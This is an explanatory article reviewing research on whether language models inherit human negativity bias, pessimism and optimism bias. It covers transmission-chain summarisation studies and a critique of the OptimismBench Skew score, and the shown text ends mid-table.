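# Do language models inherit human pessimism and threat bias in risk judgments and forecasts?

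## Human pessimism and optimism, and what inheriting them would mean

Pessimism in judgment means assigning bad outcomes a higher probability than their frequency warrants. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, along with several related effects. People pay more attention to bad news than to good news, weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and like to pass on stories about danger. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote. People now ask them how risky a treatment is or whether a company will fail, and the answers may lean toward alarming outcomes because so much human writing does.

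The evidence does not show that language models generally inherit human pessimism. Models that retell stories tend to keep the threatening details, much as people do, but their probability estimates show no shared lean toward bad outcomes. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models from eight developers for the chance that an undertaking would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. Fourteen models scored as optimistic and two as pessimistic, and post-training (the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) moved the score in opposite directions in different model families. The score is the sum of the two answers minus 100, so a model that tends to agree with whatever a question proposes will also look optimistic. The fourteen optimistic scores are therefore weak evidence of optimism, and they do not support the idea that models share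 human pessimism.

People give extra weight to bad information, but many of them also expect their own lives to go well. Psychologists still disagree about how much of either pattern is a real bias.

### From text to a probability

Developers first train a base model on a very large collection of text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text, such as a weather report, a mortality table or a horror story.

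A base model is awkward to use because it may continue a question with more questions, so developers post-train it. They train it on examples of instructions and good answers, and they use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to produce the kinds of answers that human raters, other models or automatic checks score highly.

When a user asks such an assistant for the chance of a flood, it usually generates a number, such as "15%", the same way it generates the rest of its text. The number may have appeared in its training data, the assistant may work it out step by step, as recent models often do, or it may write what a person discussing floods would plausibly write. Because the output varies between runs, Cho and Koshiyama asked each model each question five to ten times.

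Some scenarios in that study stated the base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs among comparable cases, such as an acceptance rate of 25%. All the models repeated the stated rate exactly. Their leanings appeared only when a scenario left the rate out and they had to estimate the probability themselves, which is when habits picked up from text can influence the answer.

### Measuring the direction of an error

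Forecasters usually judge themselves by calibration and by the Brier score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score over many questions is the average, and lower is better.

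A Brier score does not show whether a forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low, and neither does the description "poorly calibrated". Suppose ten towns face a possible water shortage, and five of them end up with one. Forecaster A gave every town a 70% chance of a shortage, and forecaster B gave every town 30%. For A, the five towns with a shortage each contribute (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the other five each contribute (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, for an average of 0.29. For B, the towns with a shortage each contribute 0.49 and the others 0.09, so the average is again 0.29. The signed error, which is the average forecast minus the observed frequency, distinguishes the two forecasters, at +20 percentage points for A and −20 for B.

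If someone gives the same forecast *f* to a set of events that happen with frequency *p*, the average Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². Because the second term squares the signed error, *f* − *p*, the score is the same whether the forecast is too high or too low by a given amount.

Whether a positive signed error looks like pessimism or optimism depends on the outcome's valence, meaning whether it is good or bad for the people concerned. Forecaster A's +20 looks like pessimism because a water shortage is bad, but the same error would look like optimism if the question were whether each town would find a new spring. The questions therefore need to cover both good and bad outcomes. Their wording also has to vary, because a forecaster who rates any proposed statement too likely will overestimate the probability of both shortages and new springs.

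Caution can also look like pessimism. An unsure forecaster who shades every answer toward 50% will overestimate the probability of rare events and underestimate the probability of common ones. Because most disasters are rare, this forecaster will seem alarmist when asked about disasters. Researchers would have to ask about equally rare good events to see that the error has nothing to do with harm.

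### The extra weight of bad things

Negativity bias is the tendency to notice, remember or weigh bad information more than equally strong good information. In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001), Rozin and Royzman proposed that people and other animals share this bias, that it is partly innate and partly learned from experience, and that it takes four forms. First, a bad thing has a stronger effect than an equivalent good thing. Second, that effect grows faster as the bad thing gets closer in time or space, so dread of an operation rises more steeply in the final week than excitement about a holiday. Third, a mix of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. For example, a cockroach that touches a good meal ruins it, but adding good food to a plate of cockroaches doesn't make the plate appetizing. Fourth, people draw finer distinctions among bad things than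 among good things, and respond to them in more varied ways.

Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) reviewed research across much of psychology on the hypothesis that bad is stronger than good. They argued that losing money, losing friends or hearing criticism affects a person more than the matching good event. A member of the team later told an interviewer, in the British Psychological Society's *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, that they had searched hard for exceptions and found none, and that none had turned up since. The claim applies only when all else is equal, so good events may still outnumber bad ones by a wide margin.

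Loss aversion is the form economists know best. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made it part of prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between gambles. In a simplified version, a gain of *x* is worth *x* to the chooser and a loss of *x* is worth −λ*x*, where λ is greater than 1. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at about 2.25. A coin toss that pays $150 on heads and costs $100 on tails earns $25 on average, but someone with a λ of 2.25 values it at 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 225 = −37.5 and turns it down.

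The person who refuses this bet may know that the coin is fair. Loss aversion changes how people value an outcome without changing how likely they think it is. Most of the evidence for negativity bias also concerns attention, feeling and evaluation rather than estimates of probability. Someone can be far more upset by a burglary than pleased by a windfall and still judge the chance of each correctly.

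### Judging how often things kill

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) is the classic source on beliefs about frequency. It compared people's impressions of 41 causes of death, from smallpox to heart disease, with US mortality statistics. In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, picked the more likely cause of death in each of 106 pairs. Stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students picked stroke. On average (a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of extreme answers), the students thought accidental deaths were 25 times as frequent as deaths from stroke.

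In another experiment, the researchers told one group of students that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the yearly deaths from each of the other forty causes. The table gives a few of the group's average answers.

| Cause of death | Deaths per year, from statistics | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
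| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The largest pattern was that this group overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from most causes that killed more. Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve to this pattern. Estimates for tornadoes, floods, homicide, accidents and cancer lay above the curve, while those for diabetes, asthma, stroke and heart disease, which the researchers thought of as quiet killers, lay below it. Telling another group about the likely sources of these errors did not help them avoid them.

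The students greatly underestimated the total number of deaths, and they had a distorted picture of which dangers are common. They put deaths from all diseases together at about 81,000, when the statistics gave 1.74 million. They put homicides at less than half the true number, so homicide counts as overestimated only relative to the curve. Later writers often summarise these results as "people overestimate dramatic risks", which leaves out the overall underestimate that matters for a study of pessimism.

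Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that press coverage contributed to people's misjudgments of how common different causes of death are. They counted the deaths reported in the local daily, the *Eugene Register-Guard*, on 184 days spread over 1975. Homicide was 23% less frequent than suicide in the mortality statistics, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often. The paper never reported diabetes or breast cancer as a cause of death. Tornadoes, which killed about 90 Americans a year, were the eighth most reported cause.

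For decades textbooks took this study to show that people overestimate dramatic causes of death because the media overreport them. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) combined the original data, which nobody had tested statistically on this point, with the two later studies that had collected both frequency judgments and media coverage for the same causes, one in Germany and one in Switzerland. In all three countries, dramatic causes ranked higher in the media than in the mortality statistics. The American data from the 1970s also showed moderate evidence that people overestimate dramatic causes, but neither later study did, and the pooled data were about seven times more likely if drama made no difference to people's errors than if it did.

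The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their judgments in every dataset. Pachur concludes that people often discount what they know only from the media. The analysis used ranks, which can miss finer distortions, and it covered only estimates of frequency, so news coverage could still make people more worried. A language model has no family or acquaintances whose cases it can recall. If people keep their estimates more accurate by discounting media coverage, a model trained on that coverage could end up with more distorted estimates than the people who read it.

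### Optimism about one's own life

People seem to lean toward optimism instead when they judge their own futures. In the 1980 study that gave this finding its standard form, the psychologist Neil Weinstein had 258 college students compare their own chances of 42 life events with those of their classmates. On average, they rated themselves more likely than others to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Many later studies have used a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). Some people really are at lower risk than average, but these differences should cancel out across a whole population, so an average below zero for bad events looks like a shared illusion. Researchers call this unrealistic optimism, or optimism bias.

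Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, objected that unbiased people can produce these results. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) work through an example in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. Suppose everyone knew their own future, and the 6% who will fall ill circled +3 while the other 94% circled −1. The average would be 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76, and a researcher would report optimism even though every answer was correct. For the average to be zero, the 6% would have to circle a number almost 16 times as far from zero as the majority's, but the scale stops at 3.

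Two more mechanisms have the same effect. Small samples tend to contain too few of the minority who suffer the bad outcome. People also estimate base rates too close to the middle of the scale, so they overstate the average person's risk of a rare disease by more than they overstate their own. Someone can therefore be too pessimistic about their own risk and still seem optimistic when they compare it with the average person's.

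The objection and real optimism predict different results for rare good events. Most people will never experience such an event, so the same arithmetic should make them look pessimistic about it. Harris and colleagues tested this with 40 life events and found that people did rate rare good events as less likely for themselves than for others. Average ratings looked optimistic for 14 events and pessimistic for 26. An event's perceived frequency accounted for 58% of the variation in people's answers, and its desirability explained no further variation.

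Their next experiments removed the problem by fixing the true probability. In one, 96 students saw a grid of hospital beds, with the infected ones in black, and estimated the chance that a patient would be put in an infected bed. For half the students the patient was "you", and for the other half it was a fellow student named Sarah. The two groups' estimates did not differ reliably, though students rating their own risk gave slightly higher estimates.

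In another study, 389 people judged the chance of rolling at least two sixes in four throws, and the chance that a container dropped from the air would land on a watercourse. The outcome was harmless for some participants, while for others the dice would cost them (or a stranger) $100, or the container held poison that would kill thousands. People gave higher probabilities when the outcome was bad, and again showed no sign of optimism about themselves. This "severity effect" is closer to pessimism in the strict sense than anything in the literature on negativity bias, because the objective chance was identical and only the harm changed. Harris and colleagues count only the difference between the harmful and harmless versions as pessimism. Participants averaged 23% for two or more sixes, when the true chance is about 13%, but people may misjudge a small probability for many reasons.

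Defenders of the evidence for unrealistic optimism have made two replies. *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013) argues that the statistical criticisms apply mainly to studies that compare a group with its own average, and that even there they are less damaging than they seem. The second reply relies on a different type of experiment, introduced by Tali Sharot and colleagues in 2011, in which participants estimate their chance of suffering some misfortune, learn how often it happens to people in general, and then estimate again. According to Garrett and Sharot (2023), people revise their estimates for bad events more when the news is better than they expected than when it is worse. Someone who guessed 40% and hears 30% might come down most of the way, while someone who guessed 20% and hears 30% might barely move. Over time, revising this way would make a person more optimistic.

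Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that this asymmetry is also a statistical artefact, and a 2022 experiment by Burton and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for events that were neither good nor bad. Defenders of the updating research reply that the critics' methods are flawed. The comparative ratings that made the effect famous now look like poor evidence for it, and it is still unclear whether the updating experiments support it.

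If the bias is real, it is also narrow. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, noted that experiments up to then had shown the asymmetry only in estimates about the self. In opinion surveys, people who are content with their own prospects are often pessimistic about those of their country or the world. One plausible reason is that people know their own lives firsthand but learn about the world mostly from the news.

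### Positive words, negative news

Language models are trained on far more than news, and written language as a whole leans positive. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, assembled 24 collections of text in 10 languages, drawn from books, news outlets, social media, the web, subtitles and song lyrics. They paid native speakers to rate how the most frequently used words in each collection made them feel, from 1 (saddest) through 5 (neutral) to 9 (happiest). Each word received 50 ratings, for about five million in all. The median word scored above neutral in all 24 collections. Rare words were nearly as positive as common ones, with ratings falling only about a tenth of a point for every 10,000 places down the frequency list.

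The finding does not show that a model trained on all this text will be optimistic. The raters saw single words, and "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" contain almost the same ones. Dodds and colleagues warn that the result does not make every text positive. Training also teaches a model which words follow which context, so its answer to a question about murder draws on patterns in writing about murder rather than on the average mood of the language. The selection that Pachur confirmed in three countries is strongest in that writing.

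Lichtenstein and colleagues observed that newspapers carry two kinds of information about death, daily reports of particular cases and occasional articles on the statistics. A large model's training text contains both, along with the official tables themselves. A model whose estimates followed the number of stories would estimate far more deaths from homicide than from suicide, while one that had absorbed the tables would estimate fewer. Researchers can't tell which a model does from the contents of its training text, so they have to ask it for estimates.

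### What a model could inherit

Finding that a model is biased toward predicting harm would not by itself show that it learned this from human writing. If it did, base models should show the bias before any post-training, and models from different developers should share it, since they learn from mostly the same books and websites. A bias that appears only after post-training probably comes from the raters, the example answers or the developer's policies. Human preferences could still cause it, but not through the pretraining text. Research on people also suggests at least four separate things that models might inherit, each of which would affect their answers differently.

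A human-like threat bias would affect what a model includes and emphasizes. When shortening a medical article, the model would keep the side effect and drop the recovery rate, or it would dwell on the one hazard in an otherwise reassuring report. Its numbers could still be accurate, but a reader who sees only the summary could overestimate the risk.

A model that is pessimistic in the strict sense should overestimate the probability of bad outcomes and underestimate the probability of equally rare good ones. Its answers can still be consistent with each other. Suppose a kind of project fails in 30% of comparable cases. A pessimistic model might put the chance of failure at 40% and, in the paired question, the chance of success at 60%. These answers sum to 100%, so the error shows only when they are compared with the base rate. A model that tends to agree with whatever a question proposes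 might answer 40% and 80%, which sum to 120%, so the error is visible even without the base rate.

The pattern of a model's errors can also help identify their source. If news coverage is responsible, the model should overstate heavily covered risks, such as homicide relative to suicide and tornadoes relative to asthma. If the model merely shades its answers toward the middle, its errors should depend on how rare an event is, not how dramatic. If it has a severity effect like the one Harris and colleagues found, it would give different probabilities for two questions that describe the same chances and differ only in what is at stake.

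Loss aversion can distort a model's choices even when its probability estimates are accurate. A loss-averse model would state that a coin is fair and still advise against a toss that wins $150 or loses $100. To distinguish loss aversion from pessimism, researchers have to ask for the probability and the recommendation separately. A one-to-ten rating of how "dangerous" something is doesn't allow this, because it can reflect how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, or both.

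Personal optimism is the hardest of the four to carry over to a model because it requires a self. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) adapts the human design by asking a model how likely an abstract person is to meet some good or bad situation, then how likely the model itself is to meet it. It counts a rosier answer for the model as optimism bias. But it is unclear what an illness or a promotion would mean for a language model, and its answer may depend more on what people have written about machines than on any view of its own prospects. In a milder version, Cho and Koshiyama varied whether the person facing the decision in their scenarios was a stranger, "you" or "your friend", and the score moved by less than two points in the two models they tested. If the research on people's optimism holds, that optimism depends on the difference between oneself and everyone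 else, which had little effect on these models' scores.

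## Do models keep alarming details when they retell a text?

If language models have inherited a human threat bias, it should affect which details they keep when they shorten a text. In early 2023, ChatGPT kept bad news more often than good news, and it kept safety warnings more often than almost anything else. In later studies of other models, researchers mostly measured emotional tone, which usually became more neutral. These results are compatible, because a summary can keep a warning but word it less emotionally. Neither result shows how likely a model would judge the danger to be.

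### The telephone game as an experiment

Since at least the 1930s, psychologists have used a controlled version of the children's game of telephone, which they call a transmission chain. One person reads a short story and retells it, the next person reads and retells that version, and so on. Researchers divide the original story into small pieces of information beforehand, then count how many pieces of each kind remain after each retelling.

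People show a negativity bias when they retell stories in chains, but the bias depends on the task. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) tested pairs of stories that differed in a single detail, which 1,080 British participants retold in chains of three. People passed on a larger share of the story when the detail was negative or threatening. Another 1,200 people read the same stories and only said whether they would share them online. They were more willing to share the negative version than the neutral one, but a threatening detail made no reliable difference.

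Researchers run the experiment on a language model by asking it to summarise a story, then giving it that summary with the same instruction, and so on. Each prompt includes the full text to be summarised, so a missing detail is one the model left out, whereas a person may have forgotten it.

### What ChatGPT kept in January 2023

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, ran five experiments on the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT, using material from earlier studies of people. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data. In four of the experiments, they told ChatGPT to summarise a story and make it shorter, omitting information if necessary. They ran five chains of three steps each.

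The negativity experiment used a story about Sarah, a young woman on a long air journey. It contains eight good events (the airline moves her to business class, she finds money on the ground), eight bad ones (her seatbelt is broken, the man beside her has a nasty cold) and eight ambiguous ones. ChatGPT kept a larger share of the bad events than of the good ones. The gap was about 12 percentage points (β = 0.117), or roughly one extra bad event per summary.

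One story is weak evidence for a general preference. Three of the eight good events only describe Sarah's excitement or comfort, while three of the bad ones form a small plot in which she sits beside the sick man, fails to get another seat and expects to catch his cold. A model that kept plot events and dropped descriptions of feelings would also seem to prefer bad news. Acerbi had earlier tested people with two versions of a story that differed in one detail, and that design would avoid much of this problem.

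ChatGPT also tended to resolve the ambiguous events negatively (β = 0.183). In one, Sarah sees a young man at the airport take an old woman's bag, and he could be helping or robbing her. This result is closer to pessimism than the first, because resolving the ambiguity requires guessing what happened. But the story gives no true answer to check the guess against, and "take an old woman's bag" may suggest theft to most readers of English.

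In the threat experiment, ChatGPT chose statements rather than writing a summary, according to Acerbi and Stubbersfield's supplement. It first read a short consumer report on a product, followed by eight statements about it. For a new running shoe, two statements described threats: the strap could cause sprained ankles in activities other than running, and the smooth sole could make runners slip. Two described minor drawbacks, such as a smell, and four were neutral. The researchers told ChatGPT that a friend wanted to buy the shoes and asked which statements were most important to tell him to help him make a good decision. ChatGPT picked seven statements, then six of those seven, and so on down to three. Other chains used reports on a hair dye and an acne cream.

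Threats had an advantage of 0.523, by far the largest in the study and about as large as this procedure allows. A model that always keeps the two threats has to drop one of the other six statements each time, so it keeps five of them, then four, three, two and one, which averages to half. The figure therefore implies that ChatGPT kept both threats in practically every selection. Whether this is a bias is debatable, since anyone helping a friend choose running shoes should probably mention the sprained ankles before mentioning that the shoes come only in white. With the threats set aside, ChatGPT still preferred the minor drawbacks to the neutral statements, but only by 0.070.

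The remaining experiments had less to do with danger. ChatGPT kept social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, far more often than facts about the weather or a missed lecture (0.321). It kept details that fit gender stereotypes slightly more often than details that did not (0.058). In two invented creation myths, it kept negative, social and biologically strange events more often than other content (0.076). Most of the change in every story happened in the first summary, so one request is enough to produce these effects.

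### Did the bias come from the training text?

People may attend to threats because overlooking a danger usually does more harm than overlooking a benefit, and evolution could have favoured that habit. Language models have no such evolutionary history, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that ChatGPT acquired its preferences from its training text. People remember and pass on negative and threatening stories more readily than others, so such stories are common in the books and web pages that models learn from. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of research on cultural evolution, interprets the result in the same way.

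The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. Training on many threatening stories would not by itself make a model keep the threats when it summarises one. The model could have learned this more directly from the many summaries and news reports in its training text, where people had already chosen what to keep. Acerbi and Stubbersfield write that a bias in a language model can come only from its training material, but OpenAI had also post-trained this version of ChatGPT with human feedback. If raters preferred summaries that mentioned problems, their feedback could have produced the same bias.

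Acerbi and Stubbersfield tested one model with one wording of the summary prompt. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to other models, and they call for tests with other wordings and more stories.

### What happens to emotional tone

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They wrote five versions, each expressing a different emotion, of a social media post about leaving a job after five years, accepting a new one and moving to Seattle. They asked the model to share the important parts of the post with the next AI agent, gave the result to a fresh copy of the model, and continued for 100 steps. They ran 100 chains for each emotion. A language model named the main emotion and rated the valence from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). After the last step, the researchers asked the model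 to pass the text on once more, this time to a human reader.

| Emotion in the original post | Valence at the start | Valence after 100 steps | Same main emotion after 100 steps | Same main emotion after rewriting for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 1.01 | 4.09 | 4% | 1% |
| Anger | 1.28 | 2.24 | 94% | 59% |
| Anxiety | 1.21 | 2.05 | 96% | 27% |
| Hope | 7.00 | 6.75 | 32% | 24% |
| Joy | 7.00 | 6.81 | 89% | 92% |

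All three negative posts became less negative, and the disgusted one ended up neutral. (Elsewhere, the paper gives final values of 4.93 for disgust and 2.55 for anxiety, which would make the shift larger.) A text rated 1.01 on a scale that starts at 1 has almost no room to fall, so some of this drift was to be expected. But the hopeful and joyful posts started at the opposite end of the scale and fell by a quarter of a point or less. If the chains had only moved every post toward the middle, the positive ones should have moved much further.

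In another experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara, the model removed strong feeling even when it was pleasant, which complicates the idea that the model leans positive. They wrote five posts about a similar career move that differed in emotional intensity, all with a valence between about 5 and 6. Over the chains of retellings, all five drifted down toward neutral. A post that contained both "thrilled" and "terrified" fell from 5.89 to 3.01, which is slightly negative.

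The instruction matters in other models too. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, on 20 texts by human writers. They ran each chain for 50 steps and used an automatic tool to score how positive the text sounded, from −1 to 1. When they told the models to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, the spread of scores changed little. Rude and abusive language, which they measured separately, quickly disappeared.

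Perez and colleagues also estimated the score at which the chains would settle. They fitted a straight line that predicts the final score from the initial one: final = *I* + *s* × initial. If the same rule keeps applying and *s* lies between −1 and 1, the score settles at *I*/(1 − *s*). With *I* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.5, for example, it would settle at 0.6 whether the original text was gloomy or cheerful. The estimated scores were more positive when the models had to continue the text or take inspiration from it than when they had to rephrase it, so models seem to add cheerfulness mainly when they are free to invent content.

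Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) studied single summaries, which are what most people ask for, in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* They had four models summarise 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model classified every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. Adding up their figures for each kind of shift gives the share of summaries that were more positive or more negative than the original.

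| Model | Interviews: more positive | Interviews: more negative | Reviews: more positive | Reviews: more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 14.2% | 10.6% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.0% | 10.1% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 16.4% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

When summarizing news interviews, every model made the tone more positive somewhat more often than more negative. For reviews, two models were close to even and two made the tone more negative more often, especially Phi-3-mini, which turned 21% of all the reviews from positive to neutral. The difference probably reflects the tone of the originals, since negative interviews can only become more positive and positive reviews can only become less so. Some of the shifts may also be classifier errors. The figures show little sign of a general lean toward bad news, although 7%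 to 9% of the interview summaries turned a neutral original negative.

### Why the results differ

Gemini 3.0 Flash is several generations newer than the ChatGPT of January 2023, so models may have changed. Age cannot be the whole explanation, because some earlier models also leaned positive. In *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) showed ChatGPT and two open models 800 Twitter posts expressing various emotions and asked how willing they were to share each one. The models favoured positive emotion both in sharing and in the replies they wrote. Researchers therefore found, within a year of each other, that ChatGPT favoured negative events in summaries and positive emotion in social media posts, and the tasks in these studies differed much more than the models did.

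No one appears to have directly replicated the five experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether current assistants would keep the same events from Sarah's journey. When Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2025) presented the work at a conference in July 2025, under its original title, their abstract still reported results only for the original ChatGPT.

Post-training may also make retellings more positive. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training a model to be helpful teaches it to equate "helpful" with "positive", which would explain why so many anxious posts turned hopeful when the reader was human. They did not test a base model. Perez and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of two models, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-70B, and found no marked difference in how positive the texts became. This is evidence against post-training as a general cause of the positive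 shift, but both models are older than Gemini 3.0 Flash, and the comparison did not measure which threats a model keeps.

The evidence for an effect of the prompt is stronger. Gemini preserved anxiety as the main emotion in 96% of chains when writing for other AI agents, and a single request to write for a human cut the figure to 27%. *The PIMMUR Principles (2025)*, an audit of social simulations with language models, describes a similar problem in a rumour experiment where researchers told 15 agents to be as accurate as possible and the message passed through them largely intact. The audit repeated the experiment without that instruction, and again with an instruction to be inaccurate, and attributes the accurate retelling to the original prompt. ChatGPT's strong preference for threats likewise came from a prompt about helping a friend make a good decision, which is a reason to mention hazards.

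Chain length probably matters less than the contrast between 3 steps and 100 suggests. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, anxiety was still the main emotion in every text after ten steps, while disgust had already fallen to 16%. A short chain would therefore have shown anxiety surviving, much as threats survived in the 2023 experiments. Most of the other large losses also came early.

The best explanation is that the researchers measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted whether a fact remained in the retelling, while Ghafouri and Ferrara's judge rated how the text felt. "I'm terrified that the new brakes will fail" and "The new brakes may fail" contain the same warning, but the second sounds calmer. A model that made this change in every summary could score as threat-biased in one study and emotionally muted in the other.

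In one of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, models repeatedly retold a text with four arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, one of which was the risk of violence on campus. After 100 steps, the texts still contained 29% of the key terms from the safety argument, compared with 15% from the argument about the university's reputation. About 200 people then read either the original or a version from the end of a chain of retellings. Those who read the later version rated safety as more important (4.43 versus 4.00 on a five-point scale), but the two groups did not differ reliably in their support for hosting the speaker.

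The argument for free speech survived almost equally well, at 27%, and Ghafouri and Ferrara had classed it and the safety argument in advance as the two strong ones, so this result does not show that the model favoured the safety argument because it was alarming. Still, the same model that removed the disgust from a post about a new job conveyed a safety risk well enough for readers to give it more weight.

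### Keeping a warning and judging its probability

A model can fill a summary with warnings without assigning the dangers a high probability, because what belongs in a summary also depends on how bad an outcome would be and what the reader could do about it. A pharmacist with time to mention only one fact about a medicine would choose a fatal reaction that strikes one patient in 50,000 over a mild headache that affects one in ten, despite knowing that the headache is more common.

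In an interview with Dolan (2023), *OpenAI's ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias*, Acerbi suggested that a preference for alarming details can be useful or distorting depending on the setting. For example, a model that gives daily advice to climbers should make a forecast storm prominent, but one that summarises the news should not exaggerate threats.

Summaries can still mislead readers about the size of a risk, because models often drop figures and conditions. When Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a news article about library renovations along their chains, most of the percentages and hedged phrases disappeared within a few steps, while place names and sums of money lasted. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts.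 Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the texts did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain broad generalisations. If a warning says that an acne cream can cause dizziness "if used while dehydrated", a summary could drop that condition and make the dizziness sound like a risk for every user. It could just as easily drop the conditions from a claim about the cream's benefits.

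None of these researchers asked a model how likely the dangers in its summaries were.

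## Telling pessimism from a habit of saying yes or no

The direct way to look for pessimism in a model is to ask it how likely various good and bad outcomes are. Cho and Koshiyama did this in OptimismBench and classed 14 of their 16 models as optimistic, but the score they used measures answer tilt rather than optimism. Answer tilt is a tendency to rate any proposed statement too likely (yes-tilt) or too unlikely (no-tilt), whether the statement is good news or bad. For six of the models, the paper's averages also allow a rough estimate of how they weigh good outcomes against bad ones, and the six barely differ on that measure.

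### Two questions about each scenario

OptimismBench pairs each question about the probability of an outcome with one about the probability of its opposite. In one scenario, a university student preparing for a final exam has attended most of the classes but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The model receives this description in two separate requests, one for the probability that the student passes and one for the probability that the student does not pass. The two answers should sum to 100%.

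Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 such scenarios, ten each about study, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and projects at work. They left out any figures from which a model could calculate the answer, and they chose situations for which reasonable estimates would fall between 20% and 80%. Their instructions told the model to estimate the probability whether the outcome was good or bad. They then scored each pair of answers with this formula:

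Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

The part in brackets is the chance of success implied by the model's answer about failure. The score is positive when the direct answer is higher than the implied one, which the paper counts as optimism. Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash had the highest average, +16.6. Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-5.4-mini scored +13.1, and GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. Only two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), had negative averages. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

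The scores reflect something stable about each model. They were close to zero on the 15 control questions, which stated the correct probability or made it easy to calculate. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how much the output varies between runs, moved the scores of four models by less than a point. In a comparison across six languages, differences between models were almost five times as large as differences between languages for the same model. That comparison included Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which was not among the original 16 models. It scored slightly below zero in all six languages, so negative scores are not unique to Anthropic's models.

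The models' estimates change easily with context. Cho and Koshiyama added a sentence of good or bad news to some scenarios, for example that the student had already answered several practice questions correctly. They report that a single sentence shifted estimates by about 20 percentage points, which is more than any model's average Skew. Some shift is reasonable, because a student who does well on practice questions is more likely to pass.

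Cho and Koshiyama also warned the models in the prompt that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked them to correct for this. The pattern of scores remained, which they take as a sign that the bias isn't caused only by the prompt's wording.

### What the formula measures

Removing the brackets from the formula gives:

Skew = P(good) + P(bad) − 100

Swapping the probabilities of the good and bad outcomes now leaves the score unchanged. A model that gives success 70% and failure 40% gets +10, and so does a model that gives success 40% and failure 70%. No score with this property can show whether a model's forecasts are optimistic or pessimistic.

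The table shows four pairs of answers. The second is the paper's opening example, about a startup, and the last is a pair that GPT-5.4 gave for the student's exam. The final column averages the direct and implied chances of success, (P(good) + 100 − P(bad)) / 2.

| Chance of success | Chance of failure | Skew | The paper's label | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0 | Neutral | 30% |
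| 70% | 15% | −15 | Pessimistic | 77.5% |
| 30% | 80% | +10 | Optimistic | 25% |
| 72% | 20% | −8 | Pessimistic | 76% |

Suppose half of all such projects succeed. The first forecaster is then badly pessimistic but consistent, and scores zero. The third gives failure an even higher probability than the first does, but counts as an optimist under this scoring.

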